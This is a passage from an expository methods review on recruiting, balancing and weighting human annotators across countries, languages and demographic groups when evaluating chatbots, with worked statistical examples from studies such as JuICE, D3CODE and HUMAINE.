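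The three methods' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.827), and the differences between methods did not vary significantly by country (p = 0.651). Web search had made Gemini better at multiple-choice questions about culture, raising its accuracy on Ethiopian questions from 60.3 to 74.2 per cent, but it did not make Gemini's stories seem more culturally informed. One reason is that search sometimes led Gemini to summarise a topic instead of telling a story, which annotators marked down.

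A null result is informative only if the study could have found a difference. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues calculated at least a 99.8 per cent chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.2, where f compares the spread of the averages with the spread of individual ratings. For two methods, this corresponds to a gap of 0.4 standard deviations. The study was very likely to detect a gap that large, but the margin of 0.15 in the worked example is much smaller. A single test across ten countries can also miss a reversal in one of them, and the researchers do not report each country's averages.

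The design is not fully counterbalanced, because Greeks judged stories about Greece and Ethiopians judged stories about Ethiopia. If Greek ratings were lower overall, Greek annotators might be stricter or Gemini might know less about Greece. The three methods can still be compared fairly, since each annotator judged all of them. Having annotators from every country judge every story would have separated the two explanations, but most Greeks don't know how a guest should behave in an Ethiopian home.

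Annotators who know more than one culture offer a way round this problem. *Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs* (2026) recruited six residents of Hong Kong and six of mainland China, all deeply familiar with both places. They can judge writing meant for either audience. But they may agree with one another more than other residents of the two places would, so a study that relies on them could underestimate how much the two places differ.

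### Changing the language within a country

*JuICE* (2026) tests how well language models notice cultural mistakes, and it varies language as well as country. Forty-four native speakers marked errors in chatbots' stories, ideas and advice, with ten speakers each for the United States, South Korea and Indonesia and 14 for Bangladesh. One story set in Bangladesh put a character in a coffee shop, when local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

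The researchers balanced the answers more strictly than the annotators. They collected 150 answers for each combination of country and language, used the same three chatbots throughout and gave each answer to two annotators. Outside the United States, they used both English and the main local language. Two language models also marked errors, but only errors that the human annotators confirmed remained in the final counts:

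| Country | Errors in 150 English answers | Errors in 150 local-language answers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 661 | – |
| South Korea | 1,009 | 1,107 |
| Indonesia | 907 | 1,237 |
| Bangladesh | 815 | 1,734 |

In English, Bangladesh had the second-fewest errors, but in local languages it had by far the most. A researcher who tested only in English would have concluded that these chatbots served Bangladeshis better than Koreans or Indonesians.

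Part of the difference between countries could come from the annotators, because each country's annotators judged only that country's answers. But if similar people judged the Bengali and English answers in Bangladesh, differences in strictness do not easily explain why the Bengali answers had more than twice as many errors. About 60 per cent of the errors that people found in the Bengali answers were language mistakes, so the chatbots probably wrote worse Bengali than English.

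### Matching two groups of annotators

Researchers can also balance locations across two groups of people who do different tasks. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models infer emotions from people's accounts of events in their lives. They collected 1,000 accounts from people who also described and rated their own feelings. For 500 of the accounts, five other people judged from the text what the writer had felt.

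The writers and readers all spoke English as a first language and lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. The researchers restricted residence to these countries to keep English proficiency comparable. Readers rated negative emotions as slightly less intense than the writers did. The researchers had deliberately balanced only gender across the two groups, but the mix of countries also turned out to be closely matched, so differences between British and American rating habits are unlikely to explain the gap.

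This matching keeps geographic differences from skewing the comparison between writers and readers. However, both groups lived mostly in Britain, so a finding that combines the two countries mainly describes British residents.

### The same items in eight languages

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build software that detects unsafe chatbot answers. For the multilingual test, the organisers translated English conversations into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Each language therefore had the same items, with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers.

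The organisers did not balance annotators in the same way. One person per language, or two for Japanese, checked that the translation was good and that the safety label still applied. The checks were needed because the first translations, by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, contained mistakes that affected whether an answer was safe. The organisers translated the English test again with the larger GPT-4o. With one checker per language, they could not tell whether, for example, other Arabic speakers would agree with the label.

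A second test used 437 answers from a collection about customs and laws in 50 countries. The organisers scored the software by the chance that it would rate a random unsafe answer as more dangerous than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The winning team scored 0.965 on the multilingual test and 0.483 on the cultural one. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that training on culturally neutral examples did not prepare the software for local norms. Unreliable labels may also have contributed to the low cultural score, since GPT-4o assigned them and only one graduate student checked them.

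The multilingual test used the same content in every language by translating an English idea of danger into seven others. It could therefore show whether software detects the same threat in Japanese, but not whether it detects something only Japanese people would find threatening.

Translation causes a similar problem in comparisons between chatbots. The effect cancels out if translation makes every answer slightly stiffer, but not if chatbot A's jokes are still funny in Spanish and not in Korean. Koreans will then seem to dislike A when they are really reading a worse version of it. A researcher studying Korean taste needs to separate these two explanations, but a developer choosing a product for Korea may not care which is right, because Korean users would receive the worse version either way.

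The four studies balanced different things:

| Study | Balanced | Held constant | Left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | Annotators per country; methods; requests | Gemini; English | Differences between the stories each country judged |
| *JuICE* | Answers per country and language; annotators per answer | The three chatbots | How strict each country's annotators were |
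| Sun and colleagues | Gender; the mix of countries, closely matched | First language; residence in the UK or US | Too few US residents for equal shares |
| Mendonça and colleagues | Items per language; safe and unsafe answers | Content of the multilingual test | The views of other speakers of each language |

### Who is available in each country

Equal numbers of annotators per country are hard to achieve. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) lists recruiting natives of each country among the most difficult parts of the study. *D3CODE* (2024), a study of how offensive people find online comments, recruited 4,309 annotators in 21 countries. The target was at least 100 per country, but recruitment fell short in South Korea and Qatar, according to *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), which used the same annotators.

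Balancing annotators by geography is more often difficult because a platform has few members in a country, as *PLURAL* found with Malaysia and Zimbabwe, than because of pay. *CuBEs* (2026) recruited at least five annotators for each of 12 cultures and paid local rates, including $13 an hour in the United States, $7 in Nigeria and $5 in India. At these rates, 100 hours of work would cost $1,300 with Americans alone and $900 if split equally between the United States and India.

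The available annotators may also be unrepresentative of their country. In many countries, someone who reads English fluently and takes paid work on an international website is probably younger, better educated and more familiar with foreign media than most compatriots. The *JuICE* annotators had to be proficient in English and their local language, and the researchers recruited them mainly through universities and Prolific. They also had to have lived in the country for at least half their lives, which excludes people with only a distant connection to it. But a student in Dhaka can meet both requirements and still have little in common with a Bangladeshi farmer.

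If English-speaking graduates around the world have similar tastes, a study that balances these annotators by country will make countries look more alike than they are. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem in their five-country study by using nationally representative samples and local languages, but few chatbot studies use a polling company to recruit 15,000 people.

### How much countries differ

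Choosing annotators carefully within each country matters because values vary so much among its people. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of four cultural values, including individualism and the acceptance of unequal power, and found that 79 to 84 per cent of the variation was within countries rather than between them.

Occupation explained differences in some values better than country did. Seven broad occupational categories accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power, although country explained more of the variation in the value that concerns competition and success. Comparing students in several countries might therefore capture less cultural variety than comparing students, clerks and managers in one country.

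Taras and colleagues found 79 to 84 per cent of variation within countries, but they used sample averages rather than individual answers. Their figure includes differences between a study of students and a study of managers in the same country, but not differences among the students in one study. The share within countries is therefore probably even higher for individuals. Geert Hofstede, whose surveys popularised national averages, acknowledged that country explained only 4.2 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

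In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) also found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. They analysed three large sets of surveys, one covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* reports that the examples people give of a value usually vary more within countries than between them.

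Fischer and Schwartz did find that conformity, which includes politeness and obedience, was a better candidate for a value that people in a country share. People from different countries might therefore disagree more about a chatbot's manners than about its other qualities, although nobody in these surveys judged a chatbot.

In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues defend using nations to study culture. They argue that culture is a property of groups, so wide variation between individuals does not show that a nation lacks one. They add that averaging many people cancels out individual differences and leaves the country's central tendency.

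Both sides can be right, depending on the size of the sample. If the total variance of people's answers is set at 1, Hofstede's 4.2 per cent means a variance of 0.042 between countries and 0.958 within them. An average of nine people from one country has a noise variance of 0.958 / 9 ≈ 0.106, more than twice the variance between countries. If researchers compared many countries with nine people from each, only about 28 per cent of the variation in national averages would reflect real differences. With 100 people per country, the figure would be about 81 per cent.

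National averages can therefore be meaningful in a large survey but mostly noise in a study with nine annotators per country. Small national samples matter less when comparing chatbots across the whole study, because that comparison includes all the annotators.

### Communities smaller than a country

Researchers can also balance annotators across groups smaller than a country. For *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 people from five African communities to judge illustrated AI-written stories about everyday life with diabetes. Two of the communities, the Kikuyu and the Luo, are in Kenya, so a study balanced by country would have merged them. Each person scored 40 stories about their own community on a scale from 0 to 100.

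The researchers then checked whether five language models could reproduce these scores, and reported the results by community. For the Luo stories, the models' scores correlated strongly with people's (0.82 to 0.89). For stories about the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no correlation was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. For the Xichangana stories, set in Mozambique, the models gave scores 35 to 45 points higher than people did. An average over all five communities would have hidden these differences.

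With about four people per community, one unusually harsh person could have affected a community's result considerably. The Xichangana stories were also in Portuguese, while the rest were in English, so language may explain some of the gap. Ochieng and colleagues chose the language that each community uses for formal writing, which was realistic but made the effects of community and language hard to separate.

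### Two countries are not the world

A study with annotators from two countries, such as DICES-990, can show that the countries differ, but it can't show how people in a third country would judge. If the standard deviation between groups is 0.25, as in the earlier example, an estimate from two equally populous countries chosen at random would typically miss the worldwide preference by 0.25 / √2 ≈ 0.18, however many annotators took part. With ten countries, the error would fall to about 0.08.

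*D3CODE* selected countries to maximise cultural diversity rather than at random, but it also had to consider where its recruitment company had access. Countries with well-developed online panels may resemble each other in wealth and education, so adding more of them may help less than the calculation suggests.

### When the samples differ in age

Regional samples of similar size can still differ in age and gender. *D3CODE* covers eight world regions, with 516 to 554 annotators in each. About 60 per cent of the annotators from Sub-Saharan Africa were in the youngest age band, 18 to 30, compared with 31 per cent of those from Oceania. The share of men ranged from 39 per cent in Oceania to 59 per cent in the Arab countries.

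Such differences can create an apparent disagreement between regions. Imagine that location has no effect at all. Everywhere, people aged 18 to 30 prefer chatbot A by 0.4 and older people prefer B by 0.1. With the ages in *D3CODE*, annotators in Sub-Saharan Africa would prefer A by

0.60 × 0.4 − 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.20,

and those in Oceania by only

0.31 × 0.4 − 0.69 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06.

A researcher could easily mistake this for a cultural difference. Comparing people of the same age in the two regions would show that there is none.

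Matching the samples by age would also remove the false difference, but Sub-Saharan Africa's population is younger than Oceania's, so matched samples cannot represent both. Matched samples are better for finding out whether location itself matters, while samples that follow each region's own age distribution are better for predicting which chatbot its people would prefer.

### Balancing age, gender or language

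Age may deserve more attention than country for some chatbots. In HUMAINE's British and American data, rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A study that balanced the two countries but recruited only students would have missed the age differences.

Taras and colleagues found that age and gender were poor predictors of cultural values, but their data were badly suited to the question because they knew only the average age and the share of men in each sample. A sample with equal numbers of men and women can have the same average score on a cultural value whether or not men and women differ on it.

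Gender is usually the easiest trait to balance, because any large platform has plenty of men and women. If each annotator judges every chatbot, balance matters only if men and women prefer different chatbots. If each annotator judges only one chatbot, researchers also need the same mix of men and women for each chatbot.

Language is harder to separate from country, because Koreans who judge answers in Korean and Americans who judge answers in English differ in both. Researchers can separate the two by giving bilingual Koreans answers in both languages, much as *JuICE* did, but bilingual Koreans may judge differently from other Koreans.

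Every additional trait also multiplies the number of groups. Four countries, three age bands and two genders make 24 combinations, so ten people in each would require 240 annotators. Balancing each trait separately requires fewer people, but two traits can then coincide. A study of 100 people could be half Kenyan and half Mexican, and half under 30 and half over 30, yet include only young Kenyans and older Mexicans. If the Kenyans preferred chatbot A, researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the reason was their country or their age.

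## Weighting, modelling and widening the sample in stages

Even a carefully planned study rarely ends with annotators from each group in proportion to that group's share of users. Some quotas go unfilled, and a company may have four times as many users in one country as in another. Researchers can correct the proportions afterwards if every group has some annotators.

### Reweighting the answers

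Post-stratification reweights results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A causal inference framework for poststratification*, give the example of a sample of 400 men and 600 women from a population with equal numbers of each. If 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women are obese, the raw obesity rate in the sample is 18 per cent. Averaging the two groups' rates gives the right answer, 20 per cent, and so does giving each man a weight of 1000/400 = 2.5 and each woman a weight of 1000/600 ≈ 1.67.

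Now suppose that 50 annotators from group 1 prefer chatbot A by 0.4 and 50 from group 2 prefer B by 0.1. If users are evenly split, the overall preference for A is 0.15. If 80 per cent of users resemble group 1, it is

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.30.

Each annotator in group 1 now has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each in group 2 has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Uneven weights reduce precision, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The effective sample size measures this loss:

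(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (50 × 1.6² + 50 × 0.4²) ≈ 74.

The weighted result is about as precise as one from 74 equally weighted annotators. This loss of precision is modest, but it becomes severe when a large part of the population is represented by few annotators. With 95 annotators from group 1, five from group 2 and users split evenly between the groups, the effective sample size is 19, and the five annotators from group 2 determine half of the result.

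Post-stratification also depends on assumptions that are no more likely to hold in a larger sample. Within each group, the people who took part must resemble those who did not. If every obese person avoids a survey, no weights can recover the obesity rate, as Oh and colleagues point out. If Kenyans who dislike chatbots never sign up to judge them, giving more weight to the Kenyans who did sign up will not help. Taking part must also not change people's answers, but an annotator paid to compare two chatbots may notice mistakes that an ordinary user would miss.

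Weighting also needs at least one annotator from every group, because the weight for a missing group would be its population share divided by zero. Suppose group 1 makes up 80 per cent of users and gives A 60 per cent of its votes, while none of the other users took part. A's share among all users could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if all the others prefer B, to 68 per cent, if they all prefer A. Recruiting more people from group 1 would not narrow this range.

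Reweighting sometimes changes an estimate very little. When Oh and colleagues adjusted results from a study of 10,030 Korean adults for age and sex, the estimated share of smokers rose from 25.7 to 26.5 per cent. Such a small change suggests that the sample's mix of ages and sexes had little effect on the estimate, but it doesn't rule out bias from traits the researchers left out of the weights.

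### Estimating preferences in small groups

A group with five annotators is not missing, but its average is mostly noise. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and moves small groups furthest:

estimate = k × group's average + (1 − k) × overall average

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true preferences between groups, σ is the standard deviation between annotators within a group, and n is the number of annotators in the group. The table assumes that τ is 0.25, σ is 1 and the overall preference for A is 0.15.

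| Annotators in the group | k | Group's own average | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | −0.60 | −0.03 |
| 50 | 0.76 | −0.60 | −0.42 |
| 500 | 0.97 | −0.60 | −0.58 |

Across many groups, the pooled estimates will usually be closer to the truth than the raw averages. But pooling will make a small minority whose tastes really are unusual look more like everyone else than it is. For a group with no annotators, k is zero and the estimate is the overall average. Statistical software may report a figure for such a group, but that figure rests only on the assumption that the group resembles the rest.

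### HUMAINE's statistical model

Petrova and colleagues combined partial pooling with population weights to produce HUMAINE's ranking of 28 models. Each chatbot has a global skill, θ, and a set of adjustments, u, for how much more or less each age, ethnic and political group likes it. When an annotator compares A with B, A's advantage is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3,

where u_A is the sum of A's adjustments for that annotator's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined adjustment on the same scale as a single one.

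The model then gives the chance of each outcome:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the chances add up to 1. ν describes how readily people declare a tie, and each question has its own ν. Participants declared a tie in 10 per cent of judgements about the overall winner but in 65 per cent of those about trust, ethics and safety. For two evenly matched chatbots, these rates correspond to a ν of about 0.22 and 3.7. If ν is 0.22 and A has an advantage of 0.1, A wins about 49.5 per cent of judgements, B wins 40.5 per cent and 10 per cent are ties.

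The model estimates from the votes how much groups differ by age, ethnicity and politics, starting from the assumption that these differences are small. Petrova and colleagues then average each chatbot's group adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the population, and add the result to the chatbot's skill. They call these census weights, but neither the British nor the American census collects data on party, so the political shares must come from elsewhere. The weighted ranking reflects the preferences of adults in the two countries, so a developer whose users are mostly young would need different weights.

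Weighting is easier with an additive model, which adds the adjustments together, because it requires only the share of people in each age, ethnic and political group. Ordinary post-stratification requires the share with each combination of traits, such as Asian Democrats under 35.

However, an additive model leaves out any preference that belongs to a combination of traits. In this example, four equally large groups have the following preferences for A over B:

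| | Ethnic group X | Ethnic group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Older people | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Younger people, older people and both ethnic groups each have an average preference of zero. An additive model would therefore predict that nobody has a preference, even though everyone does.

Real preferences are unlikely to cancel so neatly, and there is a practical reason to leave combinations out. HUMAINE's 22 groups require 616 adjustments for 28 chatbots. The same traits form 96 combinations, which would require 2,688 adjustments, and some combinations would contain very few people. But Homan and colleagues included combinations in their analysis of safety labels and reported strong joint effects of ethnicity and gender, which an additive model cannot detect.

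### Deciding whether a result transfers

Reweighting Kenyan annotators to match the ages of Mexican users gives a correct estimate of the Mexican users' preferences only if age explains why the two populations' preferences differ. In *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability*, Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022) argue that researchers need an explicit causal model to decide which conclusions they can carry from one population to another. They draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, then apply rules to work out whether and how an estimate from one population can be applied to another.

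*Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* turns this framework into short guidelines. Researchers should define how the populations differ, state exactly what quantity they want to estimate for each one, and use a diagram to connect that quantity to the data they can collect. For example, the average preference for chatbot A over chatbot B among Mexican adults who use a chatbot every week is a better target than "which chatbot Mexicans like", which is too vague.

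The diagrams mark differences between populations with a symbol called a selection node. According to *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology*, an arrow from this node points to each variable that differs. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives the rules for reading such a diagram, which apply only if the original result is correct for the people studied. For a preference measured in Kenya, they lead to three possible answers:

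- If Kenya and Mexico differ only in ways that do not affect the preference for A over B, the result transfers unchanged.
- If they differ in age, age affects the preference and no other difference does, the result transfers after researchers reweight it to match the ages of Mexican users.
- If they differ in something that affects the preference and that nobody has measured, such as which jokes people find funny, the result does not transfer. The researchers need Mexican annotators.

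Choosing the right diagram is difficult because ratings from Kenya alone are compatible with all three. A researcher who draws the second is therefore assuming that humour does not matter, though drawing it at least makes the assumption visible to critics. Once some Mexicans have taken part, researchers can test the assumption by comparing the Mexican participants' preferences with the reweighted Kenyan result.

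*Methods in causal inference part 3* explains that tests of measurement invariance cannot correct the bias from studying only a restricted part of a population. Students in Nairobi and Mexico City might interpret every question in the same way, but their answers might still poorly predict what other people in their countries prefer.

### Recruiting in three stages

Researchers can spread the cost of these checks over three stages and recruit more people only when the previous stage justifies it. They should set the rules for moving to the next stage before they see any ratings, so that they aren't tempted to lower a threshold the study has just missed.

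The first stage is for fixing the task. A small group that knows the users' language and culture tries the questions, discusses disagreements and rewrites whatever is unclear. The researchers then give the written instructions and some new conversations to people from the same background who took no part in the discussions. If these newcomers reach the level of agreement that the researchers set in advance, the study can move on. If they do not, the researchers should find out why, because a question is faulty if the newcomers interpret it differently, but not if they understand it and simply hold different opinions.

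With this approach, the first group's idea of warmth may shape the questions before anyone else sees them. An easy precaution is to have two or three people from the next group read the questions at this stage, though they are too few for a statistical test.

In the second stage, the researchers add a contrasting group, ideally the one most likely to disagree. They need roughly 200 people in each group to test invariance. If the questions work differently in the two groups, the study returns to the first stage. Otherwise the researchers estimate how much the groups' preferences differ, and compare the answer with the smallest gap that would change a decision. Suppose that gap is 0.25 and individual preferences have a standard deviation of 1:

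| Gap between the groups | 95% interval | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.18 to 0.22 | Treat the groups as similar for this comparison |
| 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | Recruit more people from both groups |
| 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | Report the groups separately |

The gap of 0.15 is the easiest to misread as agreement between the groups. It is not statistically significant, but its interval includes gaps large enough to matter.

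*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) warns against the same mistake in pairwise comparisons. It estimates that a 90 per cent chance of detecting a preference requires 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the winner's share of the votes minus 0.5. Detecting a preference takes about 731 votes if the winner gets 56 per cent of them, and about 2,900 if it gets 53 per cent. If a study collects only 500 votes, failing to find a winner is therefore weak evidence that two chatbots are equally good.

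The paper recommends estimating δ from a pilot study and gives an example with 50 votes, which is too few to plan with confidence. If A wins 56 per cent of 50 votes, its true share could plausibly be from 42 to 70 per cent, so the full study might need fewer than 100 votes or many thousands.

The third stage, for claims about users, requires a balanced or weighted sample. The researchers should claim that users prefer A only if the sample includes annotators from every sizeable group and A stays ahead for any plausible mix of users. If the preference for A is 0.4 in group 1 and −0.1 in group 2, a company that believes group 1 makes up 60 to 80 per cent of its users can be fairly confident that they prefer A overall, because the overall preference would be between 0.20 and 0.30. If group 1 could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent, the overall preference could be between −0.05 and 0.10. The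 company would then learn more from finding out who its users are than from recruiting more annotators.

The DICES project also recruited in phases, and each phase controlled something the previous one had not. Homan and colleagues explain that the mix of Indian and American annotators was uneven across conversations in the first phase, so the second gave each conversation equal numbers from both countries. The third phase balanced ethnicity and age but recruited only in the United States.

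Staged recruitment is slow, and developers may replace a chatbot before the third stage is over. But the first two stages are partly about the questions, and researchers can reuse good questions with new chatbots. Preferences between particular chatbots go out of date much faster.

### More conversations or more annotators

A budget for 1,000 ratings could pay for five annotators on each of 200 conversations or 50 annotators on each of 20. Studies on how to divide such a budget seem contradictory, partly because they have different aims.

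*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that human rankings of translation systems were more stable when researchers collected one rating per document than two ratings for half as many documents. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, instead recommend more annotators per item. They simulated pairs of models that assign labels such as "safe" or "toxic", and checked how reliably researchers could tell which model's labels were closer to people's. For every dataset, at least one measure worked with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten annotators per item.

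Ranking chatbots by how much people like them is closer to the translation study than to the work of Pandita and colleagues, who were testing software that imitates human labels. Such tests require knowing how opinion divides on each item. Even then, the best split between items and annotators per item depends on the measure. In an earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), more annotators per item helped when the measure was the average size of a model's errors, while more items helped when it was how often one model came closer to people than the other.

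Another question is how many different people supply the ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) compared analyses that tracked who had given each rating with analyses that did not. It resampled real ratings to create one model that matched people's labels and another with 30 per cent of its labels scrambled. With 5,000 DICES ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored that the same people had rated many conversations, and 0.045 when it accounted for this. For social media comments that the same annotators had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the repeated annotators raised the number of ratings needed on some measures from 500 to 2,500.

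A formula shows why the number of different people matters when comparing chatbots:

variance = σ_item²/N + σ_annotator²/M + σ_noise²/(N × K)

There are N requests, K annotators for each request and M different annotators in total. The first two standard deviations describe how much A's lead over B varies between requests and between annotators. If both are 0.5 and the noise is 1, then 1,000 judgements comparing A with B can give very different precision:

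| Design | Requests | Annotators per request | Different annotators | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people judge everything | 200 | 5 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Fifty people judge everything | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.14 |
| One hundred people judge ten requests each | 200 | 5 | 100 | 0.07 |

The first and last designs have the same number of requests and annotators per request, but the last has less than a third of the error. When comparing chatbots, it is usually better to ask many people for a few judgements each, if the budget covers the extra recruitment and training. Researchers who want to know how opinion divides on one disturbing reply still need many people to judge that reply.

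### Language models as substitute annotators

When a platform has no annotators from a group, researchers can ask a language model to answer as a member of it. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on 7,210 English texts by having 23 models rate the politeness of emails, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the intimacy of tweets. The study scored how closely the spread of each model's ratings matched that of real annotators from each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

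Without a demographic profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. In models trained to follow instructions, the kind that chatbots use, adding a profile had little effect on average, but the match improved slightly for White annotators and men and worsened for Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The largest drop was 0.087, for Black women's ratings of offensiveness. On a five-point scale, that is equivalent to moving about 35 per cent of the predicted ratings one step further from the real ones.

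Profiles often exaggerated differences between groups or produced differences where there were almost none. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than the overall average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the matching profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the overall average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039.

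This could be especially misleading when comparing chatbots. Occhipinti and colleagues found that profiles tended to shift ratings in one direction, largely regardless of how the group really differed. If the same happened when models rated chatbots, the shift would largely cancel out when the ratings were compared. Simulated Nigerians and simulated Americans would then tend to prefer the same chatbot, whatever real people in those countries preferred.

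The models in that study were much smaller than the leading ones, and each text had only about six human ratings, so the estimates of the real groups' opinions were uncertain too. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 rated offensiveness using demographic profiles, its estimate for people aged 50 and over was wrong by 28 percentage points. Across three age groups, its confidence intervals contained the real average only 13 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but researchers would still need to collect ratings from the people the models are meant to replace to confirm this.

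A model can still be useful alongside a small number of real annotators. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected average = model's average on all texts + average of (human rating − model's rating) on the texts that people rated.

If the model rates the shared texts 0.4 higher on average than a group does, researchers subtract 0.4 from the model's average across all the texts. The more consistent the model's errors are, the fewer human ratings researchers need.

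Mehrotra and colleagues refined this by collecting more of the human ratings from groups that the model represented badly. This reduced the error in offensiveness ratings for people aged 50 and over to 5.2 points. Collecting the same number of human ratings at random reduced it to 5.6, so most of the improvement came from using human ratings rather than from targeting them. Random collection also gave a smaller average error across all age groups (3.9 points, against 6.0 with targeting).

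*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) suggests that asking a model directly for a group's statistics is more promising than having it play a member of the group. It cites 2025 research in which models described the spread of opinions more accurately than they simulated it through role-play. Such estimates might help researchers choose a contrasting group for the second stage, but they should not count as votes from that group in a claim about users.

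### Stating the limits of a one-group study

Many studies will never recruit beyond the first group, but their authors can still tell readers how far they expect the result to generalise. In 2017 the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* that every empirical paper include a statement of "constraints on generality". Authors would specify the population, materials, procedure and historical moment to which they think the finding applies, and explain why.

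Authors who name "all adults" as their population commit to accepting a study of any adults as a fair test of their claim. Simons and colleagues also ask authors to distinguish evidence that a result generalises from a theory that it should generalise, and to treat the theory as untested.

They suggest ending with a sentence in which the authors say they have no reason to think that the result depends on anything else. In a study of one group, this is reassuring only if the authors have already listed the traits that other research gives them reason to worry about, such as age. A statement for such a study might read:

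> In March 2026, 80 undergraduates at one university in Toronto compared chatbots A and B on 40 requests for study advice in English. They preferred A. The authors expect other undergraduates at this university to prefer A for similar requests, if they use the same versions of both chatbots. Students at other English-speaking universities in Canada may agree, but the authors have not tested this. They make no claim about older people, people who did not go to university or people in other countries, because none took part and other studies have found that preferences can vary with age and country. They also do not know whether their questions about warmth would mean the same thing in another language. A replication should hide the chatbots' names and rotate the order of the answers. The authors know of no other features of the annotators, requests or procedure that would change the result.
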